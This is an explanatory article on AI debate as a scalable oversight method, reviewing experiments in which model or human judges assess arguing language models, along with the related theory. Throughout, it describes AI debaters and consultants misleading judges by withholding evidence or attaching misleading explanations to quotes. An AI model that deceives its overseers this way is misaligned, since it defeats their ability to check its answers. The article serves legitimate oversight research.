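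For a paper in an AI alignment course, Anthony Fleming repeated the experiment without making the models more persuasive and reported that debate could still be effective.

### Why stronger consultants lowered accuracy

Best-of-N sampling also made consultants more persuasive, but most of the improvement came when they were defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because models trained on human ratings already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones. Consultants defending correct answers therefore have little room to improve, while choosing among many drafts can help those defending incorrect answers find a deceptive approach that works.

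The gap between a consultant's win rates for true and false answers therefore shrank, and accuracy fell with it. The highest possible accuracy also falls as a consultant's win rate rises, reaching 50% at a 100% win rate, and the team added that end point when they fitted a line to their results. Debate has no such limit, but debaters could still have improved more at defending false answers than true ones, as the consultants did.

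Unlike the standard debater's prompt, the consultant's prompt also included the advice that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". This may have made consultants more willing to mislead. But debaters in a version where the judge could ask questions got the same advice, and their judges were just as accurate as those in the standard version, so the advice probably wasn't the main reason for debate's lead.

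### Twenty-one human judges

The team used model judges to run thousands of debates, but what people can learn from debates matters more for an epistemic tool. The team recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that supplies skilled annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. During a week of training, they judged 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged 24 hard questions without being told the correct answers.

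The team kept 21 of them, based on how often each one agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their decisions. They did not select by accuracy because a debate method has to work on questions that have no answer key. Ranking the judges by accuracy afterwards gave almost the same order.

In the final test, each judge had 47 questions over four weeks, spread across four arrangements. In static debate and static consultancy, the judge read a finished transcript, and in the consultancy GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. In the interactive versions, the human judge could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds. The final test produced 953 of the project's 6,476 judgements.

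Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions. If there were no difference, a lead at least this large would occur about 0.1% of the time in the static version and 4.8% of the time in the interactive one, so the evidence from the interactive version is much weaker. Judges also varied less from one another in debates. Most of the variation in consultancy came from cases where the consultant defended the wrong answer.

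Judges were as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones, where they could ask questions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge could have steered the debaters towards whatever was still unclear. For a model judge, asking questions lowered accuracy. One explanation is that the opponent already raises the points a judge would want to ask about.

Judges gave a confidence between 5% and 95% in steps of five, and couldn't choose 50%. The team had tried a score that rewarded honest confidence, but many judges thought the best strategy was always to be as confident as possible. The team dropped the score and had everyone play a calibration game instead, to practise matching their confidence to how often they were right.

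Human judges' confidence was closer to their real accuracy after debates than after consultancies, and if anything they were too cautious. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions in static debates, and they were right on 94% of those. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge under every protocol. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a different debate on the question, so the gain may come partly from averaging out bad debates and partly from averaging out careless judges.

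### Did more persuasive debaters help people?

The final test used only one debater, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts, so it can't show whether people judge better when debaters are more persuasive. To test this, the team gave human judges debates in which each of two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16, argued against a copy of itself. The model judges' ratings were 141 for GPT-4-Turbo, 79 for Claude 2.1 and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

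People were less accurate when either of the weaker models debated than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters. The weaker models also persuaded people less often as consultants. Both results fit the trend among the model judges. But people were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though the two models' ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the difference between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models are persuaded by different things.

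The five weeks of trials before the final test are another reason for caution. The first trial used GPT-4 with no extra drafts, and later ones used four drafts, criticisms or different prompts. Accuracy after static debates was between 86% and 92% throughout, and the final result, with 16 drafts, was 88%. Each trial used new questions, so small differences between them mean little. But people's accuracy clearly rose only between the weaker models and GPT-4, not as the team made GPT-4 itself more persuasive. Accuracy may already have been too close to its limit for extra drafts to show an effect.

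### How judges went wrong

Human judges picked the wrong answer 161 times in the final test, in 12% of the debates and 22% of the consultancies. The team read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories to find out why. A single mistake could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts after consultancy | Share of wrong verdicts after debate |
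|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | 74% | — |
| The judge trusted that consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | — |
| The side defending the correct answer chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| The correct debater didn't answer the opponent's arguments properly | — | 26% |
| Quotes could not easily show that the correct answer was right | 5% | 26% |
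| The judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| The correct answer depended on a large inference from the text | 4% | 14% |

One failed debate was about what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator turn out to be visitors from other planets. Paul is researching Earth as a source of meat, and the narrator is looking for places to send tourists who enjoy watching wars. Debater A correctly said that Paul was there for the meat and quoted his line about it. Debater B quoted the narrator's line about tourists and attributed it to Paul. Each accused the other of confusing the speakers, and A used the same quote in all three rounds.

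The judge noticed that neither debater had shown who was speaking and leaned towards B, giving its answer a 55% chance of being right. In the next sentence of the story, Paul frowns at the narrator's work because it could spoil a lot of good meat. Quoting that sentence would probably have settled the argument. B's quote had still passed the software's check.

In consultancy, the judge usually doesn't see the evidence that would expose a wrong answer. One question asked why nobody in a town has heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant was assigned to argue that he was using a fake name. The judge asked whether he might be an alien, and then whether he might be a recluse. The consultant kept quoting townspeople who didn't know the name. It never mentioned a passage in which the travellers describe their home near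 the star Canopus. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

This judge asked sensible questions but still couldn't tell whether the story lacked the evidence or the consultant had left it out. A debater defending the correct answer would have had good reason to quote the Canopus passage.

Most wrong verdicts after debates involved weak arguments for the right answer, so Khan and colleagues think the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. If so, better debaters would raise accuracy further. But 26% of the wrong verdicts involved answers that were hard to demonstrate with quotes, and a better debater might not be able to prevent those errors.

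### What the quotes contributed

To see how much the verified quotes mattered, the team ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge, could use only quotes, only its own arguments, or both. Without quotes, accuracy fell in both protocols because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher with quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments.

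The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. A judge who sees only a quote has to interpret it alone, while an explanation can make the quote seem to support something it doesn't, as Debater B's did in the Tangier debate. The main experiments still allowed both quotes and explanations, because people find arguments easier to follow and because real uses of language models involve them. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the judge would have been more accurate still if the debaters had presented only quotes.

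Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to depend on evidence that the judge can check, which will differ by field. A debate about mathematics might need a simulator, and one about physics might rely on experimental data. The stories in their study were about 8,000 tokens long, but a debater answering a scientific question might have to choose evidence from a whole body of published research. Stronger models may also know things from training that they can't trace to any source, so a debater could be right without having any evidence to quote.

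The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the story, and debate mostly failed to help when the team tried it without a hidden text. The debaters were also commercial models whose training had inclined them to be honest. The reading questions suited them partly because a long story has enough quotes to make a wrong answer look reasonable, so they seldom refused to defend one. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are deceptive to begin with.

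## Why would opposition favour the true answer?

Khan and colleagues found that debaters argue better for correct answers than for wrong ones, and that this advantage grows with their skill. Their experiments can't show where the advantage comes from or when it would disappear. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already given one reason to expect the advantage, using computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. Economists have studied a similar question since the 1980s, about sellers, lobbyists and lawyers instead of AI models.

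### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Suppose a judge can carry out only short, simple checks. Alone, the judge can settle questions that are quick to work out. With help from a single adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. A difficult sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Complexity theorists call these two classes of problem P and NP.

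Some questions have no solution short enough for a judge to check directly. Whether the first player can force a win from some position in Go depends on every reply the opponent could make, every answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game. No adviser could show the judge all of that. But two advisers who disagree can play the game out, and the judge only has to check the rules and count the score. If both play perfectly, the winner's answer is correct.

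Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters and enough turns, such a judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe this class is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

One example is counting prime numbers. Checking whether one number is prime is quick, but counting all the primes below a very large number is slow. In the debate, Alice states the total and how many primes fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until a single number remains.

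A small version shows why Bob can always expose a false total. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She correctly reports four from 1 to 8, so she has to report three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob picks the second half. She correctly reports one from 9 to 12, so she has to report two from 13 to 16, which is again one too many. Bob picks 13 to 16. She reports one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16, and Bob picks the last pair. Alice now has to say which of 15 and 16 is prime. She says 15, and the judge checks and finds that it is divisible by 3.

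If Alice had truthfully said six, all her smaller counts could also have been right, and Bob would have had nothing to attack. The judge adds a few pairs of numbers and makes one check. Each round halves the range, so a debate over the number of primes below a trillion would take about 40 rounds. Eloquence makes no difference in this game because Bob only needs to know which half is wrong.

Real debates may not meet this argument's conditions. Bob must be able to find the false half, so the debaters must be about equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute, and even an equal opponent may fail if she hides the faulty step in an argument too long to search. The parts of the claim must also combine by a simple rule, such as addition. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether narrowing gives the right result when a judgement depends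 on weighing different kinds of evidence.

The judge must also get the last check right. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference, and the judge can see whether its conclusion follows, even without understanding all the terms. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they describe the complexity results as "analogies only". In theory, debate works once judges are good enough to pass some threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for experiments with people to find out whether human judges pass it.

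The reading experiments don't test the complexity argument, because neither study had one debater split a claim into parts and the other choose which part to pursue. Khan and colleagues' judges read a whole transcript and weighed everything in it. The judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also read a finished debate, with three turns of up to 100 words from each side. The judges' accuracy in these studies is therefore not evidence for or against the argument.

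Irving and colleagues ran an experiment in which the debaters came closer to perfect play. They trained a judge model to recognize handwritten digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debating programs could see the whole image and test moves against the judge in advance. Each named a digit, one of them falsely, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The honest program won for 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine false digits fooled the judge. The figure fell to 74.4% when the liar had more room to adapt, because it didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

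### How much the judge has to check

The 2018 proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models don't, so an honest one may be unable to do the work that the proof requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs little more effort than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

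In the simplest version, one model writes out every step of its reasoning and the other points to a single step it claims is wrong. A person judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is, so a person could supervise the drafting of a long contract by judging a few sentences of it.

People's judgements vary, and the protocol allows for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first model has to leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods, and for each study it estimates how likely a person is to see such a flaw. Suppose it leaves out one study and gives a probability of 75%. If the second model objects, human raters look at that study, and the first model wins only if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The guarantee holds only if small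 changes in people's judgements cause only small changes in the final answer. The more sensitive the answer is, the more judgements the debate needs.

The 2023 protocol also fills a gap in the 2018 argument. When a process involves chance, a dishonest debater could choose random outcomes that each look plausible but are very unlikely together. The protocol prevents this by having each debater supply part of every random number, so neither can choose the result.

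The same paper gives the most direct theoretical reason for using two opposed models instead of one. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak checker can verify the work of a single, far more powerful adviser, but their proofs need a precise mathematical definition of the task. They fail when the task depends on human judgement, which the checker can consult but can't write out as rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that competition between two advisers makes efficient checking possible in these cases.

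Competition isn't always needed, however. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes 2026 work by Chen and colleagues in which one adviser is enough in some cases, for example when errors in a small share of the judgements wouldn't change the conclusion. The 2023 guarantees also require the model to write out its reasoning in steps that a person could check, and very capable models may reach some answers without such steps.

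Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much a judge has to read, in bits (single yes-or-no values). One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other gives the number of a step that is wrong. The judge reads that number, the disputed result and the two values it depends on, and ignores everything else:

bits read ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

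To settle a debate over a million-step calculation, a judge needs to read about 23 bits, of which about 20 are needed to pick out one step in a million. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one more bit. The number of bits grows this slowly for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. But the debaters in this theoretical model can compute anything, and nobody has shown that debates between real language models would need so little checking. Reading one bit is also far easier than deciding whether a study has a clear flaw.

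*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* deals with claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 published papers about it support it. If she is wrong that most of them do, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Her opponent, Bob, has about a one in four chance of finding one of those 17 by picking at random from the 66, and about a 95% chance after ten picks.

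If Alice had said that 50 papers support the assumption, one false paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Bob can win by showing that her argument is this fragile, so Alice has to choose arguments that could still hold despite some errors. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

One drawback is that some true claims may have only fragile arguments in their favour. Bob's chance of success also shrinks when the papers themselves need debating. With three levels of claims and a one in four chance at each, his chance is 1 in 64, so the debate has to run many more times. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

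### Debaters that have to learn what the judge accepts

In these proofs, the debaters can predict how the judge would rule. But debate is meant for training models, and during training they would have to learn to do this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how well they could.

In one of their examples, a proposer offers one of two answers with one of two arguments, and a critic replies. The sound argument leads the judge to the correct answer, whatever the critic says. With the unreliable argument, the judge picks whichever answer the critic's reply favours. The debaters don't know which answer is correct or which argument is sound, and the proposer changes its choice only after losing.

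The proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the unreliable argument. If the critic's replies happen to favour the proposer's answer, the judge accepts it every time and the mistake goes undetected. If the critic always argues against the proposer, the proposer loses, tries something else and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the training lasts.

The usual training goal of losing as few rounds as possible doesn't rule out a useless critic. In the worst case, a critic loses every round whatever it does, so all critics are equally good by that standard. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that a critic could have avoided.

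Even then, opposition isn't always best. In another example they constructed, opposed debaters whose strategies are optimal by the improved standard can be wrong on half the questions, while cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest exploring training with cooperating models. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the correct answer, and developers turn to debate because they can't be sure their models have that goal.

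Lechner and colleagues also found that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. In ordinary online learning, a learner is shown the answer after each question, and its error rate can eventually fall to about the rate at which those answers are wrong. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdicts. For some problems, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the number of mistakes the learner would have made with a perfect judge. Each wrong verdict therefore leads to more mistakes on harder problems.

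### Competition between interested parties

Many people have assumed that competition between persuaders keeps the public informed. In their slides *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica trace this idea through media-ownership rules, First Amendment law and adversarial courts. Economists have tried to work out when it is true.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered people who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. These people can withhold facts but can't invent them, like debaters whose judge trusts only verified quotes. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties want and what they have information about, one party may be enough to bring out the truth. For example, if a buyer knows that a seller has tested a car's brakes but the seller doesn't mention the result, the buyer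 can assume it was bad. The seller then has a reason to disclose any result that isn't terrible.

A buyer who doesn't know about the test can't reason this way. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition generally isn't enough to help such a buyer, since two sellers may both prefer to keep quiet about a fault their cars share. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, each wants to reveal whatever the other wants to hide, and the buyer needs to know much less.

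Debaters with opposite answers meet this condition because one wins whenever the other loses. In the consultancy about Haron Gorka, nobody had a reason to reveal what the consultant left out.

The comparison leaves out the limit on how much each debater can write. Suppose a story has six passages that support the correct answer and four that support the wrong one. A consultant arguing alone for the wrong answer would quote only the four. Two debaters with unlimited space would quote all ten. If each debater has room for only three, the judge sees three on each side and has to decide by how convincing the passages are.

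Opposition can also affect how much evidence anyone finds. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied information that takes effort to collect. Suppose an investigator is rewarded only if the evidence leads to a clear decision. After finding evidence for one side, the investigator has little reason to look for evidence against it, because the two might cancel out and the reward would be lost. Two advocates rewarded for decisions in favour of opposite sides both have a reason to keep searching. A single model that has to present both sides could have the investigator's problem if its training rewarded clear conclusions.

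Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied persuaders who choose what information to produce. They describe the effect of competition as "ambiguous in general", but find that competing persuaders never reveal less than they would by colluding if, roughly, each can always add to what the others reveal. In a companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2017), persuaders can always add information and can never remove what others have revealed, so competition tends to leave the listener better informed. In a written debate, however, a debater can come close to removing information by surrounding a quote with a misleading explanation, as Debater B did in the Tangier debate.

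Even where competition helps, persuaders may not reveal everything. In the laboratory study *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two persuaders revealed more in total than one did, though not everything, and the person they were trying to persuade earned more. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each persuader reveals more as the number of competitors grows, but reveals everything only as that number approaches infinity. Both results suggest that a second debater would help the judge without guaranteeing the right verdict.

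### When skill cancels out

A simple model helps to show when more persuasive debaters should make judges more accurate. It is made up for this explanation, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing the true answer (the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) are:

log-odds = (true side's skill + true side's evidence) − (false side's skill + false side's evidence)

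chance of choosing the true answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Here, skill means general rhetorical ability, such as fluency and confidence, which works equally well for any claim. Suppose the evidence is worth 1.5 for the true side and 0.5 for the false side. If the debaters are equally skilled, their skill cancels out, so the log-odds of a correct verdict are 1 and the judge is right 73% of the time, whether both have a skill of 0 or 2.

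In consultancy there is no opponent, so the log-odds that the judge accepts the consultant's answer are just the consultant's skill plus the evidence for that answer. A consultant with a skill of 0 wins 82% of the time when defending the true answer and 62% when defending the false one. With a skill of 2, the figures are 97% and 92%. If the consultant defends each answer half the time, the judge's accuracy falls from 60% to 52% as skill rises from 0 to 2.

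| Invented case | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consultancy, skill 0 | 60% |
| Consultancy, skill 2 | 52% |
| Debate, both sides equally skilled | 73% |
| Debate, evidence counts double for both sides | 88% |
| Debate, false side more skilled by 1 | 50% |

The fourth row covers a different skill, finding evidence and explaining why it matters. If this skill doubles the effect of the evidence, the true side has 3 and the false side has 1, so the lead grows from 1 to 2. In consultancy, the same improvement would raise the judge's accuracy only from 60% to 61% for a consultant with a skill of 0.

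The gap in Khan and colleagues' tournament widened, as this model would predict if better debaters were mainly better at using evidence, though other explanations are possible. Michael and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy when skilled humans replaced weak AI models. However, the AI consultants may have been unusually bad at defending wrong answers because their training had encouraged honesty.

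In the last row, the false side's extra skill cancels the true side's better evidence, and the judge does no better than guessing. A judge's bias towards the false side would have the same effect. Debaters that are copies of the same model have equal skill overall, but the model might still be better at defending false answers than true ones.

The model also assumes that the true side has the better evidence. If a story contained better quotes for the wrong answer, with evidence worth 0.5 for the true side and 1.5 for the false side, the judge would be right only 27% of the time. If both debaters used their evidence twice as effectively, that would fall to 12%.

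## In which tasks, and with which judges, has debate helped?

Khan and colleagues found large gains from debate on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Other teams tested debate with judges who could see some or all of the material, on subjects from school mathematics to moral dilemmas, and found smaller, less consistent gains. The earliest tests used the same kind of reading question as Khan and colleagues and found no gain.

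### Two null results in 2022

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY and argue for a given answer in at most 500 characters, backed by one to three quotes. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge picked a wrong one they had defended, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

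The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story during that time. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had quotes for both answers, and 71.7% when they had both quotes and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The quotes helped, and the arguments seem to have undone part of that help. Khan and colleagues' model judge also did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments.

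Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues suspected another problem was that each writer had worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing case.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten professional writers added counter-arguments with further quotes. The judges were the 16 freelancers who did best among 32 in a trial task. Judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotes, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judges who read arguments were also more often confident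 in a wrong answer, but not after the team increased the penalty for wrong answers.

These experiments were a harder test of debate than the later ones. The judges could look at the story, though only briefly, and in the main comparison they already had quotes for both answers, so the arguments could help only by adding to that evidence. In the one-turn experiment, quotes and arguments together did help compared with the story alone, by 1 to 5 points depending on the group of questions.

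### Skilled people did better than GPT-4

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, and they looked for stronger debaters. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them undergraduates on its debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. Judges could continue a debate for as many rounds as they thought worthwhile.

Judges were right after 84% of the 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. If judges were equally accurate under both protocols, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

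When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right after 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. With samples this small, a difference of ten points in either direction could go undetected, but GPT-4 also debated badly. It used about a quarter of the space available for quotes, while people used nearly three-quarters. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. On a five-point scale, judges rated it 1.6 for engaging with the opponent's arguments and people 2.5.

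GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. Because GPT-4 seldom misled judges on its own, an opponent had little to correct.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 88% after debates, compared with 78% in Michael and colleagues' study. Scores after consultancies were similar, at 78% and 80% respectively. Most of the change was therefore in how well the models debated. Khan and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 and prompted it to look for flaws in the opponent's case before writing. Choosing the best of 16 drafts probably mattered less, because judges were about as accurate in their first trial, which used no extra drafts. The comparison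 between the two studies is loose, since Khan and colleagues also trained and selected their judges.

Judges themselves caused some of the remaining errors in the human debates. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

### Questions with nothing hidden

When the judge can't read the story being debated, a debater can help just by finding the right passage. When the judge can see everything, debaters can help only by reasoning better than the judge or by pointing out mistakes. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations using 128 questions from each of nine datasets.

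In three of the nine datasets, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. These were QuALITY; a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a set of very hard science questions, for which the text was an expert's explanation. In five others, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, and the same science questions without the explanation, the debaters and the judge saw the same information. The ninth had college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

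Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, choosing the best of four drafts each time. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Only the last could handle images.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Kenton and colleagues warn that this is a low bar, because half the consultants were defending wrong answers. Comparing debate with a judge that answers without help is a harder test.

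When the text was hidden from the judge, debate passed that test for every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better after a debate than alone. All the judges, including the weak ones, did better when they read the full text than after a debate, where they saw only the passages that the debaters chose.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results depended on which model was judging. GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and so had no stronger model to learn from. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the best guide to how debate would work with a stronger AI and a weaker supervisor, and for them the benefit was small or absent.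 On the image questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well after a debate as alone.

The team also read 24 debates, on logic and on common misconceptions, in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's case. More persuasive debaters would not necessarily prevent such errors. In Khan and colleagues' reading debates, by contrast, most wrong verdicts came from weak arguments for the correct answer. In the misconception debates, half the errors came from ambiguous wording that the debater with the wrong answer exploited.

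Kenton and colleagues repeated the test of persuasiveness with five debaters, using opening arguments only. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, this advantage was slightly larger for the stronger debaters, and the judge was somewhat more accurate with them. When nothing was hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy barely changed. Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without clearly raising the judge's accuracy. The trend in the 2024 tournament therefore looks weaker on other kinds of question, and it may depend on the judge needing information from the debaters.

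### When the model chooses its own side

A chatbot normally defends the answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues reproduced this in open consultancy, where one model argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. Open debate adds a second model that has to argue for the other answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images.

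In open consultancy, the judge accepted wrong answers about as readily as correct ones. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting correct ones.

Those two changes can cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that the model prefers the correct answer on 84 of 100 questions, and an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 4 points on those questions and raises it by 20 points on the other 16. The judge loses about 3.4 correct verdicts and gains 3.2. Kenton and colleagues found something similar with their strongest judge, which was about as accurate with open debate as with open consultancy when nothing was hidden from it. Open consultancy did better when a text was hidden from the judge, and also with the weaker judges.

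If the goal is to get the right answer as often as possible, a single model that is usually right can therefore work as well as a debate or better. An opponent is more useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. This is the case in training, because each wrong answer a judge approves teaches the model to give more like it.

### A critic that is free to agree

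In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate, in which the second model also chooses its side. The judge could see everything the debaters saw. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The experiments covered 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. Software could check whether each solution was correct. In each of the five pairings, a stronger model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker one was the judge. The gap in ability was widest on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% on its own and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

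The proposers were usually right, so a judge that approved everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two scores. The first combines the share of the judge's approvals that were right with the share of correct solutions it approved. The second does the same for rejections and wrong solutions. Where 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 38%.

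On this measure, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with Gemini as debater and judge, by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, and by 14.0 points for the larger pair of Qwen models on code. The Qwen figure fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. Debate made no significant difference on code for a pair of OpenAI's gpt-oss models or a smaller pair of Qwen models. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often.

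Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successes, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could on its own, while in the two failures they were about equally good at this. Models were better at checking a solution than at writing one in all five pairings, so that did not explain the difference.

The judges also behaved differently. Successful judges worked through the problem themselves before most of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. In the two failures, judges did this much less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% in debate, and its verdicts tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it. The explanation fits the data, but with only five pairings it could easily be wrong.

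Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening stance. Debates that stopped after it gave results that were not significantly different from those of full debates, and the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time in the successful pairings. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the code problems, so the benefit came from an independent check, not from more text. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one turn and three. Rebuttals are central to the theory of debate, but they did little to help model judges in these experiments. They might still matter in training, which neither study tested.

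### An objection to the measure

When Elasky and colleagues presented their results online, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1, because a judge scores higher on it by giving a balanced mix of verdicts, even if the verdicts are guesses. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses scores 50% when it approves half of them but only about 40% when it approves 90%. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so debate could score higher without helping the judge tell right from wrong.

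The team accepted that the measure had this weakness. For the larger Qwen pair, they calculated that random guessing at the judge's own approval rates would score 49.8% in debate and 48.7% in consultancy, a gap of about one point, compared with the 14 they had measured. They also used Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions approved plus the share of wrong ones rejected, minus one, so that any random guesser scores zero on average. Debate still had a significant lead on this measure in the pairings where it had helped. In plain accuracy, the gains were 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for Qwen, so the effect is smaller than first measured but still present.

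The same researcher argued that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the protocol is closer to a grading aid. The team agreed that it isn't adversarial and said it wanted to test both kinds of debate in training. The result is therefore limited evidence about opposition, but it supports getting a second opinion from a capable checker, whether or not the checker has an incentive to defeat the proposer.

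It is also unclear whether the judges were really checking. In the team's later analysis, the judge in the larger Qwen pair classified 87.5% of solutions correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool a good critic are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop, but the team concluded that much of the time the judge was likely accepting the critic's view without checking it.

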